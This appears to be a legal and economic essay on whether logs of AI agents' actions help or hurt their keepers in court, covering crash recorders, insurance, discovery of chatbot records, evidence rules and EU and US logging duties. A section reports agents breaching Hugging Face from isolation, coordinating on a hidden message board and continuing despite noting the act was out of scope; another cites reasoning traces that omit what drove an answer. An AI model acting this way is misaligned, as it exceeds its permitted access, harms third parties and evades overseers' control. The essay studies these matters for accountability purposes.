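The data must survive a crash, and investigators must be able to read it through a standard port even if the car has lost power. The manufacturer must protect the data against erasure and explain how to retrieve it. Once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulators were considering a capacity of 2,500 entries, which they expected to last about six months. This system is a much better model for an agent's log than the crash recorder, which is triggered by a jolt.

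The recorder's clock may be wrong by up to a second, and a car at the system's top speed of 130 km/h travels about 36 metres in that time. If several events share a timestamp, the recorder must therefore show the sequence in which they happened. An agent's log would need the same feature if an approval and an order arrived in the same second.

Germany had already legislated for a simpler version in 2017. Section 63a of its Road Traffic Act, as published by the federal justice ministry, requires an automated car to store its position and the time when control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system develops a fault. Authorities that punish traffic offences can request the data. After an accident, the car's owner must also arrange for the data to go to anyone else who needs it to pursue or resist a claim. The data must be deleted after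 six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

Hoeren's *Ein Treuhandmodell für Autodaten?* (2018) says the German recording rule was meant to make it easier to prove who was responsible and to stop drivers from simply blaming the system. The law firm Noerr objected in *Dobrindt-Entwurf setzt vollautonomem Fahren rechtliche Grenzen* that data from cars would be used as evidence against their drivers. In a response published by the Bundestag, the upper house of parliament complained that the bill largely ignored consumers' interests. But a driver whose car crashed while the system was driving would want the record as much as anyone. ADAC, the German motoring club, took the drivers' side and still asked for gapless recording in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019). It complained that nobody had settled where the data would be stored or how people entitled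 to it would get it.

The manufacturer also has a less obvious advantage, which is that accident costs can stay with the car's owner even when the system was driving. In Germany the owner is strictly liable for accidents and must carry insurance, while the driver is liable only for fault. If the record shows that the system was driving, the driver may escape blame, but the owner's insurer still pays the victim. To recover that money from the manufacturer, the insurer would usually have to prove a defect, and a record of when control changed hands cannot do that. Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, in *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, find several barriers that keep these costs with the owner.

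In 2022, the UN's working party on automated vehicles said the recorder was mainly for monitoring safety and showing when the system was in control, though it accepted that people could also use the data to settle liability (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). Guidance for a newer set of UN rules would let drivers see on the car's display when the system had switched on and off. The purchasing manager, whose name is in the agent's log, has no similar way to view it.

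### The manager who clicked "approve"

An approval log is meant to show that a person was in control, but it may only identify someone to blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. A camera inside the car showed that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. The NTSB put her inattention first among the causes, but it also faulted Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

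Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. Vasquez did fail at her job, but the camera recorded her lapse in a form anyone could understand, while it took an investigation to establish Uber's failures.

The purchasing manager is unlikely to owe the supplier anything personally, since she was acting for her employer, though she could lose her job. Her approval would not protect the furniture maker from the supplier's claim, because a company cannot escape a contract by showing that its own manager agreed to the order. The vendor may gain the most from her click, because it can tell the court that its agent stopped and asked, and that the customer said yes. Under the shared rule, an approval prompt is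 therefore an easy way for a developer to create evidence that the deployer was at fault, and AB 316 still allows the developer to use that evidence.

A fuller log would protect against this. The UN recorder stores both the request to take over and the driver's response, so an investigator can work out how long the driver had to respond. An approval log with only the manager's name and the time preserves only the evidence that is worst for her. It should also store when the request appeared, what the screen showed, and how many other requests she handled that day. If the log showed that the screen said "routine bracket order, 40,000 units" and left out the new price, most of the blame would fall on whoever designed the screen. The log would also help a careful manager by showing that she had opened the contract and rejected two earlier orders.

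### What insurers ask for

Insurance changes how much a deployer gains or loses by keeping a log, because the deployer no longer bears the whole loss when its agent causes harm. If an insurer covered 95% of the losses in case 2, the company would gain $25,000 a year from its log instead of losing $1.4m, at least until its premiums rose. The insurer would then have reason to worry about extra claims, but it would also gain whatever the log saves in disputes, and it could use the log to seek repayment from a vendor or tool operator after paying a victim.

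Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, began offering optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for other business policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. These exclusions give policyholders a new reason not to want a log, because the insurer may not have to pay for a loss if the log shows that an agent, rather than an employee, sent the email that caused it.

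Insurance written specifically for AI, by contrast, gives companies a reason to keep logs. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A customer could hardly prove such a decline without records. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines insurance with certification, published AIUC-1, a standard for agents that calls for companies to log their systems' activity to support investigations and audits. The standard binds only companies that want the certificate. A company whose ordinary policy doesn't mention AI may feel no pressure to keep logs until it makes a claim.

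Car insurance offers some evidence about whether a discount can persuade people to accept monitoring. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that let drivers choose a short period of tracking in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, as the economists' argument about silence predicts, and those who did became about 30% safer while they were tracked. But adoption stayed low, even though many of the drivers who refused could have gained and the insurer knew who they were and could charge them more.

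Deployers may respond better than drivers, since a company can weigh a premium against the cost of logging without feeling watched. They may also be more careful only while the discount depends on it. A company could set tight spending limits for a six-month assessment and loosen them afterwards. An insurer that wanted evidence for both claims and pricing would have to require the log for the whole policy term and check periodically that it was still running.

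## Whether an agent's log helps or hurts its keeper in court

In the formula for a log's value, p is the chance that a court holds the keeper liable after seeing the log. Nobody can yet estimate p for AI agents from court decisions, because the leading rulings on AI records concern people's conversations with chatbots. But those rulings suggest that American judges will treat an agent's log much like a company's email, which the other side in a lawsuit can usually obtain.

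### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly because they say ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI's stored conversations could show how often this happens. In January 2025 the newspapers complained that OpenAI was deleting some of these conversations, and asked the court to make it keep them all. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had told it to delete. In response, OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

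In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to keep every output log that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang was not convinced, because users might not delete at random. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete his conversations. If many people did this, a sample of what remained would understate the infringement. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June and called this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

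The full duty lasted four and a half months, during which OpenAI had to keep data that people with no part in the lawsuit had asked it to delete. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from requests in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the conversations of accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them news sites.

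In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and Stein affirmed her order in January 2026. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but wanted to give the newspapers only the conversations in it that involved their work (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the newspapers' own admission, at most 0.006% of the sample, or about 1,200 conversations, could support their claim. Wang thought users' privacy was sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of all the conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the newspapers could use it (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026).

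OpenAI argued that its copying was fair use, which American copyright law permits. This counted against OpenAI here, because Wang reasoned that even conversations with no newspaper content could be relevant to that defence. Similarly, a company that argues its agent rarely does harm makes the agent's ordinary records relevant. If the furniture maker told a court that its purchasing agent always followed its contracts, the supplier could ask for the logs of other orders and might find a record of the night when the agent cut the price of screws.

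Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it began filtering out protected text. In July the newspapers asked her to penalise the company. They allege that OpenAI misrepresented its ability to search its data and made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They rely partly on a deposition that is largely redacted in the public documents, so outsiders cannot check much of the accusation.

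### Heppner and Warner

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether people could keep their use of chatbots out of a case.

After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Bradley Heppner asked the public version of Claude about his legal position. The FBI later arrested him and seized his devices, which held the conversations. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* notes that his lawyers conceded they had not told him to consult Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the conversations, mainly because Claude is not an attorney. He also rejected work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

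In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman who was suing without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the defendants demanded the material. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to make her produce it. According to the law firm Blank Rome's summary, he reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that people lose work-product protection by disclosing their work to an adversary, not by typing it into software.

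| | *United States v. Heppner* | *Warner v. Gilbarco* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Who used the chatbot | A defendant, without direction from his lawyers | A plaintiff acting as her own lawyer |
| How the other side sought the record | Search warrant | Discovery |
| Protection at issue | Attorney-client privilege and work product | Work product only |
| How the judge saw the chatbot | As an outsider who received the information | As a tool |
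| Result | Prosecutors could use the record | The plaintiff could withhold it |

The facts explain part of the difference. Warner had no lawyer, so nobody could fault her for acting without a lawyer's direction. But the judges also disagreed about the law, with the New York judge treating a chatbot as an outsider and the Michigan judge treating it as a tool.

Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that Rakoff got both points wrong. Attorney-client privilege has long covered exchanges with interpreters, accountants and other non-lawyers whom a client needs to get legal help, even if the client chose them without asking the lawyer. Federal rules also give work-product protection to material that parties prepare themselves, though this protection is weaker in civil cases, where an opponent with a strong enough need can overcome it. On Roth and Wexler's reading,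 some of Heppner's conversations might have qualified for protection, but he would have had to show why he needed them.

None of this would keep the bracket log out of court, because the agent wrote it while buying brackets, before anybody expected a lawsuit. If the furniture maker's lawyer later had an AI system analyse the log, the analysis would have a much better claim to protection than the log. A purchasing manager who privately asked a chatbot whether she was in trouble would be closer to Heppner's position. Deleting the conversation from her laptop might not help her, because prosecutors could seek it from the chatbot's provider. In another criminal case, *United States v. Kim*, they served OpenAI with a warrant for the defendant's ChatGPT prompts.

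### What a log must pass to count as evidence

A company may have to hand over a log that the jury never sees. To use an entry at trial, a party must show that the entry is relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that is important to the case more or less probable. Relevance is easy to show for the email in which the agent changed the price.

The party must then authenticate the log by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. An engineer could testify about how the system produced it, and a written certificate can sometimes replace live testimony. A chain of hashes would help show that nobody had altered the entries. But an authenticated log can still contain errors, such as wrong times from a faulty clock.

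AI also makes it easy to forge a convincing log. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a draft rule, 901(c), for disputes over whether evidence was fabricated with AI. A supplier who claimed that the furniture maker had fabricated its log this way would first need some evidence of it. The furniture maker would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee, which advises on the federal courts' rules of evidence, is holding the draft in reserve because few judges have yet dealt with fabricated AI evidence.

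Hearsay is a harder question. The hearsay rule generally stops a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine a program. The agent's email to the supplier would avoid the problem anyway, because it matters as an offer whether or not its contents were true.

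But an agent's log also contains statements by people, and the hearsay rule favours the company's opponents on those. If a colleague told the agent, "Head office is fine with price changes," the supplier could generally use those words against the furniture maker, because a party's own statements are an exception to the rule. The furniture maker would need another exception, such as the one for routine business records, to use the same words as proof that head office had approved.

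Finally, some kinds of evidence must pass a reliability test before a jury can hear them. Rule 702 sets this test for expert witnesses, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" but exempted "simple scientific instruments" (quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation's 2026 objection). Many commenters found it too broad. The committee's redraft covers only AI and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output.

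Most of an agent's log would fall outside even the redraft, which applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An entry such as "Order placed, 02:15" is not an expert opinion, but the agent's calculation that the market index justified a price of $3.10 might be one if the furniture maker offered it to prove the correct price. According to the draft's accompanying note, the judge would then consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. A company with a full log would meet this test more easily than one with only the result.

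The redraft is unlikely to become law soon. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish it for another round of comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask technology experts whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges have to apply the existing rules to AI evidence.

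### Why an agent's log is not an instrument reading

A flight data recorder stores airspeed as a number, without any opinion about the captain, and engineers can test the sensor. An agent's log has similar data, such as the time of a tool call, the quantity ordered and the price. But it may also contain pages of fluent text about plans, customers and rejected options.

Suppose the reasoning trace for the bracket order listed three choices: ask the manager, wait until January, or apply the new price immediately. It then continued, "The supplier is small and unlikely to object. Apply now." A juror would probably imagine a ruthless buyer. But the model might write a similar list for every order, and the remark about the supplier might not have affected what it did. A human buyer could testify about what she had meant, but a model asked afterwards generates a new explanation, which may be no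 more accurate than the first.

Experiments suggest that such text is more reliable when a model needs to write out its working. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Later that year METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran similar tests with hints that were hard to use without written working, and the traces nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. The models in both studies are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current agents, but the contrast between simple and complicated hints is still useful.

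An agent's trace seems to be better evidence of what the agent did than of what it did not do. If the trace contains a long plan and the tool calls match it step by step, a court has good reason to think the plan guided the agent. But a rival supplier's confidential quote could have influenced the price even if the trace never mentions it. A company that offers a clean trace as proof of innocence is therefore relying on weaker evidence, and it is weaker still if training has taught the model to hide bad behaviour.

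A company worried about a misleading trace can ask the judge to exclude it, arguing that the risk of confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The company can also ask the judge to instruct jurors that the trace might not describe how the system reached its decision. Jurors may find that instruction hard to follow after reading "unlikely to object" in it.

### The notes from the Hugging Face incident

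In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had been exchanging notes on a message board they had improvised. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had impossible tasks.

One agent wrote that the intrusion was "outside intended scope", then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The law firm Steptoe expects litigants to use notes like these to prove what a company knew or intended, which they usually infer from emails, drafts and calendars. Such proof can matter in trade secret cases, where someone who acquires a secret can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained it improperly. Opponents can demand agents' notes in discovery like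 any other record.

The words "outside intended scope" would help both sides. OpenAI could quote them to show that it had not assigned the agents to attack anyone. A victim could reply that the text described the attack as forbidden and that nothing in OpenAI's system acted on the warning. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that another agent held back from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its illicit access. A lawyer could make that agent look restrained or reckless, depending on which part they quoted.

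The notes are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI itself knew. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn on the job, but no settled rule extends this to software. Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, so the notes alone don't show that any person at the company knew of the plan.

Records made by OpenAI's staff would be more damaging. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using a message board and decided the evaluation did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, cleared the board and fixed the flaw the agents had been exploiting. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved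 the problem.

A victim's lawyer would read the notes alongside the alert. The alert shows when people learned of the board, and any messages already on it show what they could have read. The lawyer could use both to support a claim that OpenAI had reason to know of the danger, or was careless in continuing. OpenAI could answer that it investigated promptly and repaired what it found. A company that stopped collecting such notes so that nobody would have to read them might give its opponents evidence of wilful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge.

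Hugging Face benefited from keeping its own logs. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions, so it did not have to depend entirely on OpenAI for an account of the attack.

The public has seen only a small selection of the agents' notes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on site at OpenAI, and they state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the removals they note, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their review is a better safeguard than letting OpenAI choose all the excerpts, but a court would still need a fair sample to tell whether a memorable sentence from among 70,000 messages is typical or very unusual. Notes of this kind will probably appear again. According to Steptoe, agents in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, most of them running Anthropic's Mythos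 5, also created a shared message board.

### Counting the cases

The cases so far do not show that records usually clear their keepers, or that they usually convict them.

| Record | Effect on its keeper |
|---|---|
| Toyota's crash recorders | Mostly helped: in 39 of 58 cars, investigators blamed the driver's use of the pedals |
| GM's crash recorders | Hurt: they helped to expose the faulty ignition switch |
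| Tesla's Key Largo snapshot | Mixed: both sides relied on it, and the jury found Tesla 33% responsible |
| Heppner's conversations with Claude | Hurt: prosecutors could use them |
| ChatGPT's stored conversations | Unknown: both sides may need them to argue over fair use |
| Hugging Face's logs | Helped: they let it reconstruct the attack |

Records helped their keepers most when they showed someone else's conduct, as Toyota's and Hugging Face's mostly did. Heppner's record was of his own conversations, and a deployer whose agent works unsupervised will often be closer to his position.

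Six records are too few for a reliable count, and settlements would distort even a much longer list. Suppose two companies each have 100 disputes. The first company's log clearly clears it in 60 and clearly shows it at fault in 25. For the second company, those numbers are reversed. At both companies, the log is ambiguous in the other 15. If claimants drop the hopeless cases and the companies quietly settle the indefensible ones, only the ambiguous 15 reach a verdict, and each company might win about half. Their court records would look alike, even though the log usually helps the first company and hurts the second.

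Any count from public sources will miss many of the small disputes in which a log quickly cleared its keeper. If a supplier withdrew its complaint after seeing in the log that its own system had accepted $3.10, there would be no public record. By contrast, Toyota settled some lawsuits when owners pressed it for recorder data, and a journalist could still find the court files.

Selective publicity can bias the count in either direction. Companies have reason to publish logs that vindicate them and keep the rest confidential. Law firms that sell advice on AI records have more reason to write about a client whose chatbot conversations reached a prosecutor than about one whose log ended a dispute. Insurers could provide a much better count, because their claims files include disputes that settled and ones that claimants dropped. They would need to note in each file whether anyone had consulted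 a log and whether it changed the payout.

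## What it costs to have no log

In case 3, the company kept a log only because, under a legal rule, having none would have cost it an extra $3m a year. The law can create such a cost by requiring logs and fining companies that have none, by letting courts assume the worst about whatever is missing, or by letting officials go easier on companies with good records. Between them, Europe and the United States use all three methods, but most of the rules either have not taken effect or apply to only a few kinds of dispute.

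### Europe's postponed logging duties

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty to log what an AI system does. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products and AI with listed uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. Not every system in those areas counts, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. The furniture maker would have to keep logs of an agent that ranks job applicants, but not of its purchasing agent, because buying brackets is not a listed use.

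The Act calls a system's developer its provider.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period, at least six months |

A six-month retention period is much longer than a provider's usual 30 days, but many disputes take even longer to reach a court. The family of Naibel Benavides Leon, for example, sued Tesla two years after the crash in Key Largo.

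The Act is vague about what the log should contain. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the log must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the developer monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes do not include helping an outsider prove a claim. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police watchlist. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* finds no specific guidance on what data to record. The developer of a hiring agent might therefore log version numbers and errors but not the line in a CV that lowered an applicant's score.

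Even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls may record too little. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion between people and AI over who does what, and that ordinary logs miss this. In the bracket case, the log might show that the purchasing manager approved an order, but not whether she knew that checking the contract was her job.

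The duties to keep logs also depend on who controls the logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor stores the hiring agent's transcripts, the vendor has to keep them. But if only the company behind the underlying model has them, then perhaps neither the vendor nor the furniture maker controls them, and possibly neither has to keep them.

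None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028. The EU said that delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

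The postponement will last longer for some systems. According to the compliance company Modulos, those already on the market by the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although any that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. This gives a developer a reason to launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid redesigning it. The exemption may not last long if regulators decide that replacing the model counts as a significant change.

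The amendments in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also let the Commission relax the developer's logging duties for some regulated products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission could not relax Article 26 this way, so the deployer would still have to keep logs, but the system might record much less.

The Act's right to an explanation was not postponed, and ComplexDiscovery notes that it has applied since August 2026. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of a high-risk system may therefore be able to demand an explanation more than a year before the employer has to keep the log that would support that explanation.

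Technical standards could settle what a good log contains. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements and a shared way of describing events. It entered its final ballot on 28 August 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a European companion standard that also supports Article 12. The companion is due in May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*), and Europe is due to adopt the international standard in June 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025). If neither is delayed, developers will have about six months to apply them before the first duties begin.

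### Duties in California and in finance

Since October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep employment records for four years, including the inputs and outputs of automated decision systems. This is eight times the EU's minimum. But the rule covers only records that an employer creates or receives, and doesn't require it to create more. If a hiring agent stores a score without reasons, the employer has to keep the score but probably doesn't have to record the reasons.

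Financial firms had to keep business records and many communications long before AI, and regulators say the same rules apply to it. But it is often unclear which AI output a firm must keep. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) explains that FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, treats a chatbot's exchanges with the public as communications. A firm would find it hard to argue that it need not keep them. Output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may also be a record, but a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be.

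Nobody has settled how far the rules apply to an agent that works inside the firm. Diana thinks most firms check with their lawyers before using AI with customers and take the risk on everything else, because legal departments do not want to block AI. Some firms keep data from Microsoft's Copilot longer than usual in case a regulator later asks for it. Because the duty is unclear, some firms keep more than they may need to and others keep less, depending on how nervous their lawyers are. In Europe, banks that deploy high-risk AI will have to keep its logs with the documents financial law already requires.

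### Presuming what the log would have shown

A duty to log punishes a company that breaks it but doesn't help a victim who needs the missing evidence. In 2019, an expert group that advised the European Commission on liability for new technologies proposed a rule that would do both. The group called it "logging by design". Producers would have to build in a recorder if its data would typically be essential to establish whether a risk of the technology had caused the harm. Logging would also have to be proportionate, given its cost and feasibility, the size of the risk, other ways of getting the information, and the effect on other people's rights.

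If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the fact the log should have proved. Suppose an agent controls the ventilation in a workshop, fumes build up, and a worker falls ill. The log should show whether the agent received an alarm, but nobody recorded alarms. The court would presume the agent had received one, and the company could try to prove it had not. The worker would still have to prove his illness and anything else the log would not have shown. If the operator had to pay because of the presumption, it could recover the money from a producer that had failed to supply a recorder.

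This proposal is well suited to dealing with degraded logs because the penalty applies to each missing fact, so a company gains nothing by leaving alarms out of its log. But the EU has not adopted the proposal. The Commission proposed a weaker version for fault-based claims in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

The new Product Liability Directive adopts part of the idea. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also require the defendant to present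 its evidence in an accessible form, so handing over a million unlabelled log entries might not be enough.

The directive applies to manufacturers, including developers of AI systems and components, and in some cases to importers, distributors and online platforms. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, but one that only uses an agent does not. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use for work. The ill worker could sue the ventilation agent's developer. The bracket supplier could not use the directive, because it is a company and has lost only money.

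A developer that never recorded alarms has no alarm log to withhold, so this presumption does not arise. The worker could still get a presumption of defect in two other ways. First, the court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm he suffered. The directive's preamble gives the lack of a legally required logging function as an example, but Article 12 will not require logging for any AI system until December 2027 at the earliest. Second, the court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the worker shows that it is likely. He might be able to show this without a log, but the developer's failure to keep one does not prove that a defect is likely.

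### American courts and logs that never existed

American federal courts punish parties for losing evidence but not for never creating it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs lost electronic records, applies only if a party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit that was under way or foreseeable, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to repair that harm. The judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Judge Donato found that Google had this intent when it let its chats disappear during the Epic lawsuit.

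Suppose the furniture maker's agent had logged its emails and the company deleted the log after the supplier complained. The supplier could ask for sanctions under the rule, but it would probably get none if its own mail server still had the email, because that copy would replace the lost one. If the furniture maker had switched off logging a year earlier, it would have had no log to lose.

The committee that drafted the rule explained that it creates no new duty to preserve evidence. It added that a party might have to keep records under some other law without owing that duty to its opponent in a lawsuit. An employer that broke California's four-year rule could therefore get into trouble with the state and still avoid an adverse inference in federal court. (State courts have their own rules on lost evidence, and some are stricter.)

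On its own, Rule 37(e) gives a company a small reason not to create a log, since a company with no log can't fail to preserve one when a dispute begins.

A company with no log can still lose simply because it has the burden of proof. If the furniture maker says the supplier agreed to $3.10, the furniture maker will generally have to prove it. But the lack of a log hurts a company only on points it has to prove, and may help it a lot on points its opponent has to prove, such as carelessness.

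### What federal prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how federal prosecutors should judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from September.) When prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they already consider how well it tried to prevent and detect crime. They should now also consider whether its records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions, warnings and actions, and of what the AI did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) illustrates the test with an example nearly identical to the bracket case, in which an agent reprices a supplier contract, emails the supplier and places the order overnight.

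The memorandum suggests that prosecutors ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began. If the company chose zero data retention, the memorandum suggests asking whether that was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. The last question is particularly important for companies that rent their agents, because they may have stopped the provider from keeping records without keeping any themselves.

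Blanche also wrote that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular recordkeeping procedure. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible program even if it failed to prevent a crime, especially if the company detected the crime early enough to fix the problem and report it. A log could therefore earn a company credit even when it reveals an offence. But the same log might help prove the offence, and the company cannot know in advance which effect will be larger.

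An official quoted by the Department of Justice (2026) said the guidance was meant to provide predictability. Companies can learn from it what prosecutors will ask, but not how much a good answer will help them. It also affects only companies that come under federal investigation, so it doesn't help the supplier, whose dispute over the price of brackets is not a crime.

Regulators that deal with companies more regularly may have more influence. On the same day, New York's financial regulator asked firms to say by 16 February 2027 whether they can tell an agent's action from a customer's, and how they document that the customer authorised it. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Microsoft feature, still in preview, that could help firms answer part of this by giving agents on employees' computers their own identities. A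 company's records can then show which agent requested access. Microsoft keeps those records for seven days on its free tier and 30 days on paid ones, and they do not fully describe the agent's work.

### The third case again

To compare these approaches, suppose a missing log costs the company in case 3 the same $3m a year under each. A duty to log creates a 20% yearly chance of a $15m fine. A presumption raises the chance of liability to 0.8, as before. Prosecutors' discretion creates a 5% yearly chance of an investigation in which good records would save the company $60m.

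Suppose the company can instead choose a degraded log. It costs $0.1m, like the full log, and brings $0.15m of operating benefit, but it contains nothing that would help or hurt anyone in a dispute. Suppose also that any log meets the duty, but courts and prosecutors look for the missing facts.

| Rule | Yearly gain from a full log, compared with none | Yearly gain from a degraded log, compared with none |
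|---|---|---|
| No rule (case 2) | −$1.4m | $0.05m |
| Duty to have a log | $1.6m | $3.05m |
| Presumption about missing facts | $1.6m | $0.05m |
| Prosecutors' discretion | $1.6m | $0.05m |

All three rules make a full log better than none, but a company under the duty does best with a degraded log. A higher fine would raise both figures in that row equally, so the degraded log would stay $1.45m ahead. A duty produces full logs only if it specifies what they must contain, as the UN rule does for cars with automated lane-keeping, and somebody checks them.

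The presumption works better, but only if it covers enough of the company's disputes. If it applied to five of the ten, a full log would gain the company $0.1m, just beating the degraded one. If it applied to four, a full log would lose the company $0.2m. A presumption limited to injured individuals, like the one in the Product Liability Directive, might change the choice of a company that makes household robots but not that of one that sells purchasing software. The effect of discretion similarly depends on the odds of an investigation. If the yearly chance were 1% instead of 5%, a full log would lose the company $0.8m.

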